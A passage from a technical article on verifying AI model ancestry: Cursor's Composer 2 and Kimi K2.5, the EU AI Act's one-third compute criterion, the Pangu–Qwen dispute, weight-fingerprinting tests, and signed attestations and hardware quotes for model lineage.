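After the discovery, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base", according to Dataconomy, and that the rest went into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the compute at 85%.

However, a model's abilities may not divide in the same proportions as the compute. Cursor tested both models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, where Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7, hardly more than the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5, though Kimi K2.5 scored only 65.1 in Cursor's own test setup. Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 over two other open models partly because it did best on a test of coding knowledge, so some of Composer 2's programming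 knowledge came from the base model.

Cursor's critics mostly don't deny that it built something of its own. The Decoder finds nothing wrong with fine-tuning an open model and objects only to selling the result under a new brand without naming the base model. VentureBeat argues that business customers need to know the base model to judge security, legal compliance and their dependence on foreign suppliers. Both positions are compatible with Robinson's figure.

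At the launch, Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 had been trained exclusively on code, according to The Decoder. That could be true only of Cursor's share of the training, and the technical report describes even that data as mostly code. The base model, Kimi K2.5, is a general model that also handles images and video, so a customer who believed Sanger would have been wrong about what Composer 2 had learned from.

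### The one-third criterion

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, so applying it requires knowing who produced the model. A provider is someone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do.

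The European Commission (2025) considers a modifier to be the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took $C$ and the modification $M$, the condition is

$$M > \tfrac{1}{3}C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{C}{C+M} < \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

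A modifier therefore becomes a provider once the base accounts for less than three quarters of the total. If the base's share is one quarter, as Robinson stated, $M$ is $3C$, nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the modification's share is 85%, so $M$ is about $5.7C$, or 17 times the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". If Cursor's figures are right, Composer 2, released eight months after the guidelines appeared, was such a case.

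Cursor might reply that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, but it allows exceptions for models that lack generality. Sanger had said that Composer 2 wouldn't help anyone with their taxes or write poems.

A signature from Cursor would be good evidence of whose name the model carries, which is one part of the legal definition, but it would not help with the one-third test, which requires training records from both companies. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original counts as posing systemic risk.

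Even if Cursor had become a provider, it might not have had to tell its users about Kimi, because a modifier's duties cover only the modification. A modifier has to document its changes for authorities and for companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the data it added.

The Commission chose compute because it expects a modification of that size to change a model noticeably. But small modifications can matter too. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, may take so little training that the company doing it would not become the provider under the one-third test. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg proposed in 2025 to consider the kind of modification as well. They count jailbreaking and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial, and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial.

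The Commission has said its approach may change, and its guidelines aren't legally binding. There is no clear sign of a revision so far. The official page still had the July 2025 text in May 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a review of the amended Act by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no change to the criterion, although its dates for the guidelines conflict with the Commission's.

Chains of modifications are harder to judge. Suppose three companies retrain a model one after another, and each uses 30% of the compute that went into the version it received. The total compute grows to $1.3^3 \approx 2.2$ times the original, so the first developer's training makes up only 46% of it. If each company compares its compute only with that of the version it received, none of the three becomes a provider. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* warns of loopholes for fine-tuning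 along the value chain. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep track of successive changes, since these could add up to a new model. For a company that may release a new version every five hours, this means keeping a running total of its changes.

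## A disputed ancestry: Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Cursor admitted almost at once that Composer 2 descended from Kimi K2.5, but Huawei denied building Pangu Pro MoE on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B when critics accused it of doing so in July 2025. Huawei and Alibaba had both published their models' weights, so anyone could test them for shared ancestry with a weight fingerprint. The fingerprint in the original accusation was weak evidence, but a much stronger one later also suggested shared ancestry.

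### A correlation of 0.927

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. The model has 72 billion weights and is a *mixture of experts*. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, released about nine months earlier, is a *dense* model, which uses all its weights for every token. A developer can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its weights into a larger network and training that network further, which researchers call *upcycling*.

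On 4 July, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on GitHub, accused Huawei of upcycling Qwen2.5-14B. Its signatories called themselves the Honest AGI Community and named no institution. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

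Each layer of a language model has four matrices for *attention*, the mechanism that relates a token to the tokens before it. Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which gives four curves per model with one point per layer. They then measured how closely the curves of two models correlate. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

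They also checked models of known ancestry. NVIDIA's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 had almost the same curves as Meta's original. The curves also remained similar between one of Alibaba's small models and the model Alibaba openly upcycled from it.

The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day that it had trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, which it said was properly licensed and marked. That would explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse a model's code without its weights. The accusation soon disappeared from GitHub.

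### Why the correlation is not enough

Commenters on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations cannot show whether two models are related. The objection was reasonable, because a standard deviation reduces a matrix of millions of weights to one number. Suppose the layers of one four-layer model have standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and those of another have 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The correlation is 0.98, even if the models share no weights. If networks of similar design tend to develop larger weights in deeper layers, their standard deviations will correlate without any copying.

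Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested this statistic and others on more than 110 pairs of models. This statistic gave high scores to pairs that share a base. But it couldn't reliably separate models trained independently by different companies from models of different sizes in the same series, so the score doesn't consistently rise with how much two models have in common.

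Their replacement measure is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights, which is the standard deviation times a constant if the weights average about zero. They also include the matrices outside attention, which presumably accounts for most of the improvement. A correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to examine the individual weights, but it didn't prove copying.

### Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself

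An investigator who finds that two models are similar needs to know how similar they would be if they were unrelated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate this without training new models. The method relies on the order of hidden units being arbitrary, which also lets a copier reorder them to change a model's digest without changing its outputs.

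Before training, a program sets the weights at random, and every order of the hidden units is equally likely. The usual training methods treat all units alike, so shuffling the units before training would produce the same model with its units shuffled. Each shuffled copy of the finished model was therefore as likely to arise as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies *exchangeable*. An independently trained model is no more likely to resemble the actual order than a shuffled one, but a fine-tuned model is, because fine-tuning leaves the units where they are.

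In the small network from the section on renamed copies, the weights into the two hidden units are (0.75, 0.5) and (−0.25, 1.0). Suppose a suspect model has (0.76, 0.49) and (−0.24, 1.01). The squared differences add up to 0.0004 for the original order and 2.52 for the swapped one. With only two possible orders, an unrelated model would be closer to the original order half the time, so the fact that the original order is closer is weak evidence of copying. With ten hidden units there are 3,628,800 orders, and the original would be closest by chance only once in that many cases.

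Real models have far too many orders to try, so the test draws $T$ shuffles at random and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar to the suspect as the original}}{T + 1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The p-value is exact, meaning that if the models are unrelated and the test breaks ties at random, a value of 0.01 comes up exactly 1% of the time. This holds for any measure of similarity, any training data and any method of training the suspect model, so a developer who knows how its own model was trained can test another developer's model.

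Zhu and colleagues also have a faster version of their test that can produce much smaller p-values. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each layer. The program pairs each one with a unit in the other model, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If the models are related, it mostly pairs unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the pairing is random if they are unrelated. A rank correlation test on the pairing gives a p-value for each layer, and the program combines the p-values from all 32 layers.

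They tried the method on 21 public models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, each with a p-value below about $10^{-308}$. Between Llama 2 and four independently trained models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2-70B.

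Comparing the models' outputs worked less well. Code Llama is descended from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

The exact test protects developers from false accusations, but a copier can evade it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that each hidden unit in a Llama-type model has two rows of input weights, called *gate* and *up*, and a copier who moves a unit has to move both. The program pairs up the units of the two models twice, once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs. If the models are related, both pairings recover the copier's shuffle, so they agree.

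This robust test has no exact guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be, and its results for related pairs were almost zero. It still linked Vicuna to Llama 2, the model Vicuna was fine-tuned from, whichever one of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward blocks the researchers replaced with a block trained from scratch. It gave no false alarm for two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

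### Aligning the embeddings

Ruichong Zhang, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tested Pangu itself in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025). The paper's method, MDIR, starts with the *embeddings*, the rows of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. What each coordinate stores is as arbitrary as the order of hidden units, so two models trained independently use unrelated coordinate systems. Someone who copies a model can reorder the coordinates, but the pattern across thousands of tokens remains.

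MDIR looks for that pattern in three steps:

1. It takes the tokens that both models' tokenizers contain and puts their embeddings into two matrices, $E$ and $E'$, with $n$ numbers per token.
2. It finds the *orthogonal matrix* $\tilde U$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that best turns one set of embeddings into the other.
3. It finds the reordering of coordinates $P$ that comes closest to $\tilde U$, and measures the match as $c = \operatorname{Tr}(P \tilde U^{\mathsf T})$. The *trace*, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $c$ can be at most $n$.

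Suppose one model represents two tokens as (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.8), and another represents them as (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3). Swapping the coordinates turns one set exactly into the other, so $c$ takes its maximum value of 2.

If the models are unrelated, $\tilde U$ should be a random orthogonal matrix. For any one reordering fixed in advance, the trace then behaves much like a standard normal variable, and the probability that it reaches a large value $c$ is roughly $\exp(-c^2/2)$. But MDIR picks the best of all $n!$ reorderings. The probability that at least one of them reaches $c$ is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so

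$$p \le n! \cdot \exp(-c^2/2).$$

The second factor is an approximation for large $n$. For traces above half the maximum, the true probability is even smaller.

In the example with two coordinates, the formula gives $2 \cdot e^{-2} \approx 0.27$, so even a perfect match would mean little. Now take $n = 896$ and $c = 325.9$, about 36% of the maximum. Since $896!$ is about $10^{2258.0}$,

$$\log_{10} p \le 2258.0 - \frac{325.9^2}{2 \ln 10} \approx 2258.0 - 23063.4 = -20805.4,$$

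and $p$ is at most about $4 \times 10^{-20806}$. Zhang counts a result as significant below $2 \times 10^{-23}$, which for $n = 896$ takes a trace of only about 102.5.

### What MDIR shows for Pangu

The tokenizers of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B share 101,486 tokens. Their embeddings gave a trace of 3,862 out of a maximum of 5,120. The table compares this with some pairs of known ancestry. The last column is back-calculated from the p-values and the models' embedding sizes. Its values are easier to compare than the p-values, which depend heavily on embedding size.

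| Pair | Relation | p-value | Trace as share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and its Instruct version | Fine-tuned | $10^{-171{,}931}$ | 1.00 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Trained further on a large scale | $10^{-1{,}384{,}545}$ | 0.71 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Upcycled | $10^{-361{,}049}$ | 0.63 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE** | **Disputed** | $10^{-3{,}222{,}373}$ | **0.75** |
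| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | Independent | Not significant | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Independent | Not significant | – |

Alibaba is known to have upcycled one model from another, and Pangu's embeddings match Qwen's more closely than those two models' embeddings match each other. Zhang found similarly strong matches in the attention matrices and in the blocks that Pangu applies to every token.

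A probability like $10^{-3{,}222{,}373}$ is hard to take literally, because the formula assumes that every rotation is equally likely for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein prove this in the 2026 version of the paper for embeddings filled with fresh random numbers, but training may favour some directions over others. Zhang estimates that rounding errors could also halve the trace in a bad case, though the formula would still give about $10^{-793{,}000}$ for Pangu. The controls are more persuasive than the exponent, because MDIR detects no relationship in unrelated pairs and Pangu scores in the range of known descendants.

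Similar training data is unlikely to explain the match. Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. MDIR matched models with the same starting weights and different data, but not models with the same data and different starting weights.

MDIR gives the same result if the two models are swapped, so it cannot show which one came first. Zhang relied on the release dates to determine the order and concluded that Pangu reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei may instead have started from another descendant of Qwen2.5-14B, or both models may come from an unpublished ancestor. In any of these cases, Huawei is unlikely to have trained Pangu from scratch.

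Huawei may still have done most of the work on Pangu Pro MoE. Its technical report describes training the model on 13 trillion tokens, and that training could have started from somebody else's weights.

### Removing what all trained models have in common

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published a faster test in August 2026. It applies to *residual* networks, which include nearly all current language models. In such a network, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The block first multiplies its input by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and later by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two together, leaving out the nonlinear step in between:

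$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}.$$

If a copier shuffles the hidden units, $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $P W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $W_{\text{out}} P^{\mathsf T}$, but their product is still $M$. The product also stays the same if the copier scales up the weights into a unit and scales down the weights out of it by the same factor. The test therefore doesn't require a search for the permutation or scaling the copier used.

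Comparing $M$ directly would be misleading, though, because training gives $M$ a large component along the identity matrix in every residual network. Take two unrelated blocks:

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.9. Almost all of this comes from the −3s on the diagonals. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal entries from the diagonal. This leaves

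$$R_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose similarity is 0. The *centred residual score* of two models is the average similarity of these remainders over all blocks, after the program has worked out which blocks correspond.

They tested the score on language models with about 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories.

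| Model compared with the original | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Merged with a LoRA adapter | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30–70% of weights set to zero) | 0.937 |
| Trained from scratch to imitate the original | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The lowest score of any descendant was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights removed, while models that were not descendants scored at most 0.004.

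The score also worked on the public descendants of Llama-2-7B. Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996. Code Llama, which had gone through much more training, scored only 0.336, but none of seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. Comparing the weights one by one works about as well unless the hidden units have been shuffled, which removed more than 93% of that signal in four public models.

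With seven unrelated models for comparison, the formal p-value can't be lower than 1/8. The case for Code Llama's ancestry therefore rests on the size of the gap rather than on a probability like MDIR's. The test also requires both models to have the same width and number of layers.

A copier could probably defeat the test by rotating the coordinates of the whole network, which changes the remainders. Thakur and Khoury argue that rotating a Llama-type model changes its output, because the model multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. But the copier could first multiply those scales into the next matrices and set them all to 1, without changing the output, and then rotate. An investigator might notice that the scales are all 1, or could undo the rotation before running the test, as MDIR tries to do.

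### Searching for an unknown ancestor

Investigators can use these tests only if they already suspect a particular ancestor. Cisco, which sells security products, released a free program called the Model Provenance Kit that can also search for an ancestor. It compares a new model with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) covered the release on 30 April.

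The kit combines five measurements of the weights into a score between 0 and 1, and counts two models as related if they score about 0.70 or higher. It compares the geometry of the embeddings, their lengths, the normalisation layers, the size of the weights in each layer (similar to the curves in the Pangu accusation) and a sample of the weights. It leaves the tokenizer out of the final score because many independently trained models share one.

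Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and the kit misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width or rebuilding the vocabulary, so the kit seems to have missed about 7% of the related pairs without wrongly linking any unrelated ones. Cisco chose the pairs itself and set the balance between the five measurements empirically. It didn't say in its announcement whether it used other pairs to set that balance, so the kit may make more mistakes on new models.

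According to Cisco, the program first compares the models' configurations, and if their architectures are identical, it can classify them as related without loading any weights. This is puzzling because Cisco also says that independently trained models often share an architecture, and reports that the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent model of the same design. The first stage presumably uses other information too. A user who needs evidence of inherited weights should check that the program has compared the weights.

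In August, Cisco and its research partner VAIL used fingerprints to test whether a model's publisher and country reliably indicate its technical ancestry, and concluded that they do not. Their main example, according to Techzine, was NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which they compared with Alibaba's Qwen. They found that traces of an earlier model can survive further training and release under another company's name. Townsend (2026) presented this in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* as a warning to companies that try to avoid Chinese models by checking labels.

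Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* cautions that the analysis doesn't show where the training data came from, whether the earlier developer still has any access, or whether a deployment is secure. Cisco has a commercial interest in companies worrying about hidden ancestry, but the kit's code and fingerprints are public, so others can check its results.

Cisco calls the condition it found "provenance entanglement". The term covers inherited training data and other dependencies as well as weights, and one of the two fingerprints measured behaviour. A trace of Qwen in another company's model could therefore mean that the company started from Qwen's weights or trained on text generated by Qwen.

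### Inheriting weights and imitating answers

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. If the new model starts from random weights, it may come to behave like the original without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distillation raised the new model's agreement with the original by 1.4 percentage points, while the centred residual score stayed near zero.

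Weight fingerprints cannot settle much of the political argument about copied models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Capabilities can be extracted by collecting a model's answers, without access to its weights. A weight fingerprint would then show no relation even if the accusation were true, and investigators would have to examine account records or the models' behaviour instead.

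Developers can also combine weight reuse with distillation. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling from larger models. MDIR still detects the shared weights, with a p-value of $10^{-6{,}918}$, and Zhang and Goldstein could identify which 16 of the larger model's 32 layers Meta had kept. A distilled model is a descendant of the model that supplied its starting weights, whichever models' answers it learned from.

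### Fingerprints compared with signatures

A signature from Alibaba on Qwen2.5-14B would have failed to verify against Pangu's weights. Weight fingerprints still work after heavy retraining and don't require either developer to cooperate or prepare anything in advance, but an investigator needs both sets of weights.

A fingerprint also doesn't show who released either of the files it compares. If Huawei had signed Pangu, the signature would have shown that the weights Zhang tested were the ones Huawei released. Because the tests are symmetric, a dishonest company could fine-tune Qwen, claim that the result was older, and accuse Alibaba of copying. The fingerprint would correctly show that the models are related, but not which came first. To defend itself, Alibaba would need dated evidence, such as a logged signature or, in this case, a well-documented public release.

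The EUF-CMA guarantee for signatures covers every efficient adversary, including those using methods nobody has thought of. The p-values in these papers give only the chance that two unrelated models look related. They don't limit what a copier can do to hide the relationship between two models.

In a comparable security game for fingerprints, the adversary would receive the ancestor's weights and have to produce an equally good descendant that the test classifies as unrelated. None of these papers proves that winning this game is hard. Zhang suspects that further training with large steps, especially on the embeddings, might defeat MDIR. Thakur and Khoury attacked their own score on a small network. Bringing it down to the detection threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. They don't know how those losses would change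 for a large language model or a cleverer attack.

A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained the model from scratch, especially if the developer had a reason to hide the ancestor and knew which test to expect.

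## Signed statements of descent

Investigators need weight fingerprints mainly when a developer hides or disputes a model's ancestor. An honest developer can instead name the model's parent in an *attestation*, which is a signed statement about a file. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in where they put the parent's name, but in all of them a signer can name the wrong parent and still produce a valid signature.

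### Where to name the parent

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that every fine-tune or quantisation requires hashing and signing the model again. Developers then have to decide whether the child's signature should refer to the parent's. One proposal in the OpenSSF signing project, which maintains the OMS format, is to leave the parent out, because the child consists of new files and its signature should cover those. A careful fine-tuner would still check the parent's signature before starting.

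Under this proposal, the parent belongs in a separate *component list*, usually called a software bill of materials. Of the two common formats, CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field that lists ancestors, and SPDX has *relationshipType_ancestorOf*, which shows that one element has the same lineage as another but is older. A fine-tuned model's list would also include the training data and any new software. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA called for such lists for AI in 2023, and the G7 countries' agencies issued guidelines in 2026.

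A component list can be incomplete without being false, so a fine-tuner who leaves out the parent model hasn't lied. SPDX lets an author write NONE to state that a model has no further relatives, or NOASSERTION to avoid saying whether it has any. A customer who cares about ancestry should therefore insist on one of these two entries.

The rival view is that the build record should name the parent model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how a publisher built a piece of software, and its supporters treat fine-tuning as a kind of build. Under SLSA, anything a build fetches is a dependency, which would include the parent model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose recording much more about a training run, including the batch size, random seeds, accelerator type and output digests.

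ralphbean, in *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, reads SLSA's dependency list more narrowly, as a list of what the build process needs rather than what the product contains. The specification doesn't settle the matter. It also says of the list that "completeness is best effort", so a platform could omit the parent and still comply.

The choice matters because the developer normally writes the component list, while the platform that ran the job writes the build record. If an independent company runs the platform, a fine-tuner can't simply type a different parent model into the build record.

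A newer SLSA draft covers files that a company brings in from outside. At the draft's highest level, the company's platform must record whether it found and verified each file's build record. The platform may enter "unavailable" if the supplier published none, or "not-attempted" if it didn't check. A fine-tuner could therefore meet this requirement for a base model whose origin is unknown.

ralphbean recommends in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the model signature not cover other attestations. Anyone who passes the model on can then delete a separate statement of descent without causing a signature check to fail. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean expects some companies to drop attestations when they copy a model to an internal registry. The suggested defence is for users to reject models that lack an attestation of a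 certain type from a certain signer, which only works if they know which type and signer to expect.

### Claims by named parties

CoSAI recommends treating every attestation as a claim by a named party. The claim can be about a model's digest, how somebody produced the model, or some other property, such as a test score. All three kinds of claim end with the words "as attested by identity A".

Users first decide whether they trust A, then check the signature. If A's claim turns out to be false, they trust A less. This is a realistic way to read a statement of descent, but it deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie. CoSAI also writes that consumers can believe the contents if the signature is valid, which is true only if A is honest and well informed.

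CoSAI handles linking differently from the OpenSSF proposal. At the second of its three maturity levels, "signature chaining" cryptographically ties a model to the models it depends on.

### The IETF draft

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) takes linking furthest. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and this one expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a successor.

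Sharif proposes five kinds of signed record, for the training data, the weights, an optional quantisation, the deployment on a server and each answer the model gives. Every record after the first contains the digest of an earlier one. The quantisation record has these fields:

| Field | Content | What a verifier needs to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| attestation_type, version | The kind of record and the version of its format | Nothing further |
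| source_model_id | The name of the original model | The original model's record |
| source_weight_hash | The digest of the full-precision weights | The original weights |
| source_weight_signature | The signature from the original model's record | That record and its signer's public key |
| quantization_method | The format, for example gguf-q4_k_m | The quantised file |
| quantized_hash | The digest of the quantised file | The quantised file |
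| layer_manifest | For each layer, its name, the digests before and after, the largest error and the mean squared error | Both sets of weights |
| model_weight_attestation_hash | The digest of the original model's record | That record |
| quantization_tool, quantization_tool_hash | The program's release and the digest of the program file | The program, and a repeat of the quantisation |
| timestamp | The time, as the signer gives it | An independent timestamp |
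| issuer, signature | The signer's name and an ECDSA signature on P-256 | The right public key |

A publisher who filled in this record would disclose more than most publishers of quantised files do. The digest of the program file is especially useful because it identifies the exact build, including the compiler settings. But the record has no field for the importance matrix, and "gguf-q4_k_m" names a preset that publishers modify, so a verifier often couldn't repeat the quantisation from the record alone.

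The source digest covers the weight tensors "in canonical order", not the files, so harmless edits to a file's metadata don't change it. However, Sharif doesn't define the order, so two programs might compute different digests for the same weights.

Linking records by digest may also make it hard to replace their signatures. Publishers may want to sign old records again with another algorithm because P-256 is in doubt. If a record's digest covers its signature, which the draft leaves unclear, a new signature changes the digest and breaks the link from every later record.

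The draft mentions fine-tuning but has no record for it. A fine-tuner would have to use the ordinary record for weights, which links to training data and has no field for a parent model. A fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 would then look like a model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data.

Sharif lists false claims about a quantised model's source among the threats. But the draft's nine-step procedure for checking a whole chain consists of verifying signatures and comparing digests, and skips the quantisation record.

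### A false parent in a valid chain

In the toy model, a chain can pass all such checks and still be wrong. The model's developer publishes the original weights (digest 26) under a licence that requires companies to credit it. The developer also publishes an unrelated model with the weights 0.25, −0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 (digest 370) under a licence without conditions.

A fine-tuner trains the first model using the larger of the two training steps shown earlier for the toy model, and the result has the digest 405. To avoid the credit requirement, the fine-tuner signs a statement that 405 descends from 370. (The draft has no field for this, so the example adds one.) Somebody else then honestly quantises the fine-tuned model. The new file has the scale 12435, the codes 5, 4, −2 and 7, and the digest 650.

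To sign a statement, each party applies the toy hash to the numbers in it and signs the result. The quantiser's statement also includes 817, the digest of the fine-tuner's statement, to link the two.

| Signer | Signed content | Digest of content | Public key | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | File 370 | 370 | (3233, 17) | 2967 |
| Fine-tuner | File 405, parent 370 | 817 | (3337, 79) | 1886 |
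| Quantiser | File 650, parent 405, previous statement 817 | 717 | (2747, 7) | 1932 |

A user who downloads the quantised file hashes it and gets 650. All three signatures verify. For example, $1886^{79} \bmod 3337 = 817$, which is the digest of the fine-tuner's statement. The links match too, so the user concludes that the file descends from the freely licensed model, although the true ancestor, 26, doesn't appear in any of the statements.

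The signature is genuine even though the statement is false. Unforgeability prevents anyone else from signing in the fine-tuner's name, but it does not limit what the fine-tuner can sign. A truthful statement, with 26 as the parent, would have had the digest 705 and an equally valid signature.

The links do make it harder to change a statement later. If the fine-tuner replaced the false statement with the true one, the quantiser's link to 817 would no longer match. Anyone who kept the old statement could also prove that the fine-tuner had signed it, which may matter in a licence dispute.

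Omitting the parent leaves less evidence. If the fine-tuner signs only "file 405" and mentions no parent, the chain starts there, as it would for a model trained from scratch, and checking signatures cannot reveal a parent that nobody has named.

### Testing the claim against the weights

Someone who has both files can recompute the errors in Sharif's quantisation record. If a layer has weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and the quantised file yields $\hat w_1, \dots, \hat w_n$, the two errors are

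$$\max_i |w_i - \hat w_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - \hat w_i)^2.$$

The toy file 650 has a mean squared error of 0.0019 against its true source, the fine-tuned model, and 1.14 against the unrelated model. Recomputing the error would therefore expose a quantiser who named the unrelated model as the source. But the error against the original base is also 0.0019, because fine-tuning moved each weight by only about 0.001, much less than rounding did. The check may therefore fail to distinguish a file's immediate source from the model that source was fine-tuned from. Sharif also lets implementers decide how much error to accept, and an attacker can hide small, carefully chosen changes within any such tolerance.

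Repeating the quantisation is more precise. Quantising the fine-tuned model gives 650 again, while quantising the base gives 945. This requires the full quantisation recipe, as it does with real GGUF files. With the recipe, a single match identifies the weights the quantiser started from, apart from differences that rounding erases.

Neither test helps with the false statement in the example, because it concerns fine-tuning, which has no small rounding error to recompute and which outsiders can seldom repeat. If outsiders have all the weights, a fingerprint could show that 405 resembles 26 and not 370. If the fine-tuner keeps the weights or the training data secret, the remaining option is to have someone or something trustworthy monitor the training.

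### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change. The hardware can also sign a report identifying the program running there. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses such reports as evidence of how a model was made. It runs on an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in its confidential mode.

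A fine-tune with PAL\*M works as follows:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine containing the PAL\*M software. Intel's TDX module hashes the software before it runs.
2. Someone requests a fine-tune and specifies the base model, the data and the settings. The request includes a challenge, such as a timestamp, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
3. PAL\*M loads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them there. The operator can't have one model hashed and another one trained.
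4. The graphics processor does the training over an encrypted connection. It also supplies a signed token that describes its firmware and configuration.
5. PAL\*M hashes the finished model. It passes the name of the operation, the challenge and all the digests to the TDX module.
6. The processor produces a report with these digests and the digest of the software. A separate protected program from Intel checks the report and signs it. The signed version is called a *quote*.
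7. A verifier checks the signature, the challenge and the digests of the software, using reference values from Intel and NVIDIA for their parts. The verifier then compares the digest of the base model with the one its developer signed.

The quote amounts to a claim that

$$M_{\text{new}} = \text{Opt}(M, \text{tokenizer}, \text{settings}, \text{data}),$$

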